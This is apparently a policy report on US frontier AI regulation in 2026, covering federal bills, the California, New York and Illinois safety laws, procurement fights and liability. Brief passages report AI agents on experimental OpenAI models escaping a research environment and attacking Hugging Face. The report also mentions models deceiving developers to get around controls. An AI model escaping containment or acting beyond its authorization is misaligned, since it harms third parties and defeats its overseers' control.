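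Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the text, and the resulting FRONTIER Act has narrower preemption. It would override state law on three subjects, all about catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and criminal law, and set rules for the AI they buy. This won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in an endorsement that Capitol Releases carried. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable.

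The new clause is broader in one respect, because it has no expiry date. The June draft would have let states regulate these subjects again after three years, when legislators could have seen whether the federal rules worked. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could do so only if Congress passed another law.

The clause would also bar California and other states from requiring a developer to obtain certification or "other approval as a condition of" releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would not require such approval at the federal level either. A supporter of pre-deployment gatekeeping could reasonably prefer no federal law to this one, unless the emergency power seemed valuable enough to make up for the loss of state authority.

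The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors clearly meant it to cover existing statutes.

The SAFE AI Act would instead leave states free to add their own rules. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so objections to preemption come from both parties. The main difficulty in writing a bill that can pass is that broad preemption loses Democrats and safety groups, but a bill without any preemption may lose the Republicans who want a single national standard. It may also lose companies, because it gives developers new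 duties without relieving them of old ones.

### Whether officials should be able to stop a model

The argument for letting the government block a launch is that an audit alone can't stop a developer from releasing a model the day after an auditor finds a serious fault. ARI accepts that private assessors might eventually do most of the checking but argues that government "must always retain the authority to act when the private layer fails". Fines are a poor substitute, because a company can treat them as a cost of doing business and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

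The events of June 2026 are another argument for a law. Officials who believe a model is dangerous will look for some power to stop it, and without a statute they may use one that Congress designed for something else. With a law, developers would at least know what officials have to prove and how to get an order lifted, so even a company that dislikes regulation has a good reason to support a narrow power to stop models.

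The best reason for caution is the risk of political favouritism. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and so could use a stop power to punish a company or help its competitor. The government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 make this worry plausible. Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can point to the written findings, notice to Congress and eventual court review, which would make a blatantly political order hard to sustain.

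Even a short order might do harm, because a developer could lose 40 days of sales before reaching a judge, just when its model is most valuable. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official, and also chooses the hearing officer. If Congress is worried about favouritism, it would make sense to let a court review provisional orders within about a week.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter safeguard in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that became public in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would make the power much harder to abuse, but also harder to use in a real emergency, when the evidence may be incomplete. Safety advocates considered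 the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The safeguard also suits Anthropic, which has more reason than most to want a judge involved, though that does not make it a bad safeguard.

The objection that matters most to the White House is that each month of delay to an American model could help Chinese laboratories catch up. This risk is greater with a licence, which would delay every frontier model, including the safe ones, than with an emergency order, which delays one model and leaves its American competitors free to carry on. Delaying a public release may also hinder Chinese laboratories, because they can't distil an American model until they have access to it. The objection is stronger against orders that stop development or internal use, both of which the FRONTIER Act would allow, because those orders could halt research as well as the product.

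Opponents of regulation also worry about small developers, who can't afford a large compliance department. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to heavy spending on AI, so smaller companies can spend their time on technology instead of paperwork. This is a good answer for frameworks and audits, since few start-ups have spent $1 billion. The emergency power applies to anyone who has trained a model above the computing threshold, including small companies, but a small company with such a model could be just as dangerous as a large one.

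The thresholds may exempt too many companies. A developer counts as large only if it has both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even if it was training one of the most capable models in the world. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

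Some safety advocates worry, conversely, that officials would almost never be able to use the stop power. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. The weakness in Fable 5, for example, probably would not have met the act's standard, since Anthropic and Commerce could not agree on whether it mattered at all. A high standard protects developers from arbitrary orders, but under it most worrying models would launch on schedule, and companies would have little reason to seek clearance first. A narrow stop power alone is therefore unlikely to create a gate in practice.

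### Prospects in the next Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, had pushed for a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

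On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged House leaders to move AI bills quickly. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The delay came at least partly from House leaders, who had chosen not to bring the bills to a vote. Two weeks later, Speaker Mike Johnson was still calling agreement "elusive".

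Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors seem to have planned for this, because in late November, with little time left to pass a law, they released an outline and were still asking experts for advice on the text.

A change of party control in either chamber brings new committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. This matters less for the FRONTIER Act than for most bills because it has three sponsors from each party. It could matter more in the Senate, where Cruz used his powers as chair to cancel a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The Senate talks also depended on who would run the tests. Whoever runs them would have much of the control over a model's release if the results were used to decide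 whether to block it. Stan reported that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so neither party can expect to pass an AI law alone. The rule favours bills that require less of companies, because a senator who wants a licence and one who wants no regulation may both settle for disclosure and audits. It also lets any 41 senators block a bill, whether they support preemption or oppose it. Party leaders might avoid some of these obstacles by attaching a short AI provision to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, as senators tried to do with an antitrust exemption in 2026.

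The president would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. In June the White House was sceptical of anything that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump sounded more flexible in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

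These statements are compatible if Trump means he would accept light duties but reject a licence. He might well sign a bill like the FRONTIER Act, since it gives his Commerce Secretary a clear emergency power and overrides state laws that the industry dislikes. Its exclusivity clause would be harder for him to accept, because it would limit the presidency as well as the Commerce Department. He would have much less reason to sign the SAFE AI Act, which lets states go further.

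A law that requires frameworks and audits, with a narrow emergency power, therefore has a reasonable chance of passing in the next Congress, though the dispute over preemption could easily block it again. A law that makes developers wait for federal approval is unlikely while Trump is president, but a serious accident could change that quickly. Although nobody had died, OpenAI's disclosure in July led to the kill-switch bill within days.

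## State laws that make safety frameworks enforceable

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws require the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks that developers were already writing voluntarily. A voluntary standard has thus become binding in parts of the United States, though none of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

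### From promise to legal duty

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023 and that sixteen companies promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. In those years, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it had deceived its customers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has attached penalties to developers' safety promises since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews these measures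 when deciding whether to deploy a model.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance or about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will not release a model that scores above 60% on a test of virology skills until outside experts have tried to defeat its safeguards. Its new model scores 70%. If the company launches the model without bringing in the experts, it breaks the law by departing from its framework. If it knowingly publishes the score as 55%, it breaks the law by making a false statement. But if it had written 80% into the framework, it could lawfully launch the same model without outside experts.

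The company can also raise the threshold later, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could change the figure to 80% on 1 March, launch on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. Attentive readers might notice the change sooner, because the transparency report due by launch would still have to summarise the company's risk assessments and their results.

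SB 53 binds companies without requiring them to get approval before deployment. The developer chooses the threshold, arranges the tests and decides whether to launch, and no official has to see the results before launch. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose.

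The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large, and the leading companies earn far more. Paying the fine might cost a company less than delaying an important model by a month, though the company could have to explain in court why it broke its own safety rules.

Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 instead of relying only on its existing safety policy. There may be good practical reasons for this, but keeping two documents lets a company limit its exposure by putting its most ambitious promises in the one that the law does not oblige it to follow. The company still could not misdescribe those promises, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

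### How the three laws compare

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both follow SB 53 closely. All three define a catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
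| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Duties before release | A published framework, and a transparency report by launch | Same, plus a disclosure statement on file | Same as New York, but no framework until 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
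| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York in the Senate-passed text |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency |

The Illinois penalties come from an earlier version of the bill, which the state Senate passed. In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

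These laws affect developers well beyond the three states. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, and a developer is unlikely to keep separate safety practices for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* made the same point earlier about California's law alone, because most major AI companies operate there.

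New York and Illinois come closest to a gate by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. Like the similar filing in the FRONTIER Act, this is only registration, because the RAISE Act gives officials no procedure for refusing a complete statement. A developer that fails to file in New York owes $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

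The New York office can also make rules, and it may consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. It could learn a good deal about unreleased models this way, but the power to demand information does not obviously let it delay a release.

### The bans that governors rejected

Legislators in California and New York first passed bills that would have prohibited some releases outright. Neither prohibition got past the governor.

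California's attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. In an early version, a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and accredited outside certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. A later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set duties for each stage of a model's life:

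- Before training a model, the developer needed the ability to shut it down completely.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
- It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm.
- From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year.

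Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk themselves and could have launched without asking permission, so the bill would not have created a licence. It differed from SB 53 mainly in the standard a court would apply afterwards. A court would have compared a company's conduct with a standard of reasonable safety that the company did not write, rather than with the company's own promises, as under SB 53.

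Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly committee's list of what they cut includes a requirement for independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying the result "does a little, not enough".

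New York came closer to keeping its ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

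Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, and signed the changes in March 2026. These removed the ban and the injunctions and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews also cites pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

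Hochul's objection has some force. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to help kill 100 people, so a developer could not have been sure in advance that a launch was legal. Yet American courts routinely decide whether a car maker or a surgeon took reasonable care. The vagueness might even have led to a form of pre-deployment gatekeeping in practice, because a cautious developer that feared an injunction would have had good reason to consult officials before launching.

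California's Attorney General might still try to stop a model's release. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, and the state's unfair-competition law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. The Attorney General could argue that releasing a model in breach of the developer's own framework is such a practice. This argument is untested for frontier models, and it would not apply to a dangerous model whose developer had followed its framework.

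### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and 12 others, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Several basic questions were still open after ten months, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

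The writers know the subject well, but two have since joined organizations involved in it: the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Anthropic.

SB 53 probably changed what companies publish less than one might expect. Many already had frameworks, and the law accepts a model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a launch, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. The bigger change is that large developers can no longer quietly stop publishing these documents.

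Checking these documents is harder. ARI objected in 2025 that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text largely supports that complaint. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But it gives officials no right to test a model or to see the unredacted framework on request. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General that access to the framework. *Trust but Verify* is more favourable to the law but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

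Another weakness is California's definition of a critical safety incident, which probably did not cover the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

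New York's June 2025 text was broader and covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A break-in like OpenAI's could well have qualified.

Starting 1 January 2027, California officials will release summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. They must anonymise and aggregate the information, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Outsiders will therefore struggle to judge any one company's record and will learn about enforcement mainly when the Attorney General goes to court.

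### How an audit could become a gate

Illinois's SB 315 restores the audits that California removed. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley (2026) describes the law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

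Suppose an auditor finds in March 2029 that a developer skipped tests its framework requires, and the developer plans to launch a new model in May. The finding would become public by April, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the audit provisions do not require the developer to fix the problem before its next launch, so it could still release the model in May without running the tests.

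Legislators could close that gap by prohibiting new releases until the auditor confirms that the developer has corrected any material failure. They could also let the state refuse a disclosure statement that arrives without a satisfactory audit. Either change would create a legal gate if an official had to accept the result. Even without either change, a developer that promised in its framework not to launch with an unresolved audit finding would face a penalty for breaking that promise, at least until it changed the framework.

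The Illinois auditor, like the FRONTIER Act's, does not judge whether a company's rules are good enough. If release depended on passing the audit, a developer with lax rules could release a dangerous model, and one with strict rules might have to delay a harmless model because of a missed test. An annual audit is also a poor fit for developers that release models every few months. A useful gate would require reviewing each important model against a standard that the developer did not write.

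Making an outside audit a condition of release would give a private auditor great influence over a launch worth billions of dollars, so states would want a say in who could do the work. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, which the June federal draft would have licensed. Illinois is still the only state that requires outside audits under an AI law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would stop states from making such audits a condition of release, at least for catastrophic risks.

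### Pressure from Washington

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because that requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

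The Justice Department later intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). A ruling against a discrimination law would not necessarily threaten a law about catastrophic risk. SB 53 and its successors also require less of companies than many regulations do, since developers mostly have to disclose their own rules and follow them.

A challenger could still argue that forcing a company to publish its views on risk violates free speech, or that California is in effect regulating a national market. The Supreme Court weakened the second argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California pork law that covered meat from pigs raised in other states. The free-speech argument looks stronger against the duty to publish a framework than against the duty to follow it, but the two duties are hard to separate because the state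 cannot easily enforce a framework it has never seen.

States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The threat of litigation may have encouraged states to copy California's text, since nearly identical laws weaken the complaint that companies face fifty different sets of rules. But companies had already been asking for consistency, so states might have copied the text without that threat.

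The administration could weaken SB 53 more quietly through federal contracts. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a secrecy clause in an agreement for classified testing might excuse a developer from publishing some of the results.

Federal standards could also strengthen the state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as SB 53. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. If the Super Intelligence Force published suitable guidance for its planned reporting system, California could make that guidance enforceable against any developer that chose it, even if it remained voluntary under federal law.

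## Purchasing rules, lawsuits and insurance

State laws such as SB 53 penalise a developer that breaks its own safety rules. Even without a new statute, customers can refuse to buy a developer's models, courts can award damages against it, and insurers can withhold cover. If they did this to developers that skipped outside review, they could turn a voluntary practice into a condition of doing business. As of early December 2026, none seems to have done so for frontier models, though several lawsuits were adding pressure to do so.

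### What government buyers ask for

A purchasing rule works through a contract. The vendor supplies evidence, which can be test results or just a signed statement about its safeguards, and the buyer decides whether the evidence is good enough. The federal government is a large customer, and in 2026 it rewrote many of its contract terms for AI.

On 5 June, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to test the AI systems they adopt for qualities such as reliability and security. Officials had until 3 October to propose standard test methods, some of which may be classified.

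These tests apply when an agency adopts a system, which may be well after its public launch. Under the memorandum, agencies are also supposed to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and close the gap between what the public can use and what staff can use. A developer could still release a model to the public before giving it to the Pentagon's testers.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that found a dangerous weakness might therefore need official approval before fixing the military's version. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum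 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn these policies into contract requirements.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, wrote its own AI clause. The first draft would have let the government use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's own safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The GSA dropped that licence from its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza adds that the new draft applied only where a large language model would process government data. In early October, the GSA issued the clause for use in new contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The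 dispute over the drafts mostly concerned data and the government's rights as a user, and had little to do with testing before release.

The Pentagon's October guidance to its contracting officials had yet another aim, to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A model could satisfy both principles and still be very good at breaking into computers.

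California has tried a certification instead. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order does not call for an independent test, and its list omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, though officials could add to it. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

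The certification could still influence companies that sell nothing to California. Ropes & Gray uses it as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can set expectations across a market. A bank that wants assurance about a chatbot might find it easier to ask for California's form than to write its own. But the bank would get the vendor's own description of its policies, which is much weaker evidence than a government test of the model.

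### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's harshest use of its purchasing power in AI arose from a dispute over how the military could use a company's models, not from a skipped safety review. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused.

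Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The exclusion also prevents defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

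Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

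On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

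The dispute shows how quickly a buyer can act, since only ten days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and the removal order. It also shows that purchasing rules won't necessarily make AI safer, because a buyer that can demand safety tests can also demand that a vendor give up a safeguard. In this case, the Pentagon used its power against a company that wanted more limits on its model than the Pentagon did.

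Losing the contract did not stop Anthropic from releasing models. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months after the removal order, and they stayed on the market until the export-control letter forced them off. Purchasing law lets the Pentagon decide what it and its contractors use for defence work, but not what a hospital or a foreign bank buys. The contract was also worth only $200 million, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

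A purchasing condition would act more like a gate if many large customers adopted the same one, but California's order works against such uniformity. It requires the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from the designated company.

### Negligence and the custom of an industry

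A court looks at a developer's conduct after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the person suing must show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their injury. The evidence usually includes what the developer knew, what a precaution would have cost, and what its competitors did. A judge or jury decides whether the developer was careful enough.

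Competitors' practices matter because they suggest which precautions are practical. But industry custom is only evidence, and courts can find that a whole industry was careless.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard a storm warning on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand held their owner liable even though few tug companies supplied receivers at the time, writing that "courts must in the end say what is required". The case was technically about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but it has become the standard authority on custom in negligence.

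Hand later suggested how a court might decide, in another barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution and:

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, its burden should be compared with the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside review would cost a developer $20 million in fees and delayed sales. Without the review, the model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $5 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $50 million. If the review would halve that chance, it would prevent $25 million in expected losses for $20 million, and skipping it would be negligent. If it would only reduce the chance to 0.8%, it would prevent $10 million in expected losses, and skipping it would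 be reasonable.

The answer depends on how much a review reduces the risk, which nobody can estimate well for a frontier model. Juries rarely do this calculation anyway, and are more likely to be influenced by an email showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for another week of testing.

Causation is probably a bigger problem for plaintiffs. Besides showing that a developer skipped a review, they must show that the review would probably have found the flaw that hurt them and that the developer would have fixed it. The developer will also argue that the criminal who used its model is to blame. A plaintiff can overcome these arguments, but it may take years, with the model on the market the whole time. Lawsuits can therefore influence a launch only if developers expect to lose them.

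### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The first big test of this kind of pressure comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face over the public internet for more than two days. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his office alleges that this was one of at least 80 such incidents.

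Bonta's case uses two old and flexible parts of California law, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the public at large, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The office's announcement does not list SB 53 among the claims, perhaps because that law's definition of a critical incident probably did not cover the break-in.

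Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying that it tested models under strict controls. If a court agrees, a safety policy that no law required could help establish the company's liability.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but as a legal defence it resembles the tug owner's argument that other tugs had no radios either, and it might not work any better.

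In an earlier suit with a narrower claim, filed on 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) accused OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts the obvious defence that the agents acted without the company's instruction. Under that law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

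This does not automatically make OpenAI liable. LASST still has to prove that the company acted "knowingly", which is hard if OpenAI thought the agents were contained. LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, so it must also show that it was injured itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). A court might not accept that. Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff, but it had not sued. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access rather than money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

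All of this happened during testing, so a review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. The case could make some developers warier of testing dangerous abilities. But a careful company should respond by testing in a better-sealed environment, since an untested model would expose it to a different lawsuit later.

Florida has asked a court for something closer to pre-deployment gatekeeping. On 28 September its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, requested an order that would block OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The first part would require OpenAI to have outside oversight even to continue its research. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. The request looks ambitious because the suit alleges that ChatGPT encourages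 young people to commit crimes and violence, and a judge could address that without supervising all of OpenAI's research.

State attorneys general don't seem to think their own lawsuits are enough. In September a bipartisan group of 25, including Bonta, asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing.

### Rewarding review with a safe harbour

The threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but they have to guess what a jury will consider careful. A safe harbour reduces that uncertainty by giving legal protection to companies that take specified steps. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. NIST's framework is still voluntary for private companies in Ohio, but the defence gives them a financial reason to follow it.

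Congress or a state could do the same for frontier models. Suppose a law presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it gave CAISI access for 30 days before release and fixed any serious problem that CAISI found. A plaintiff could still win by proving that the developer had hidden evidence or been reckless. If the review cost $20 million and the presumption cut the developer's expected legal bills from $50 million to $15 million, the developer would save $15 million overall by submitting its model, so it would have a reason to submit even if no official forbade release without review.

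The protection has to depend on what happens after the review. If developers earned it just by submitting a model, they could submit a dangerous one, ignore the findings and launch with less legal risk than before. A weak review would have a similar effect, because injured people would lose some of their right to sue for very little gain in safety. The Senate negotiators' proposed duty of care would make a safe harbour more attractive, since companies value legal protection more when they are more likely to be sued.

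A developer claiming protection would also need to prove in open court that it had completed the review, which is difficult if the review is secret. CAISI could solve this with a short certificate recording when it tested a model and whether the developer dealt with the findings, without revealing the tests.

### Testing as a condition of insurance

Insurers helped make electrical products safer without a general federal requirement to test them. When electric lighting spread in the late nineteenth century, faulty wiring and equipment caused fires that insurers had to pay for. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, persuaded insurers to support a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

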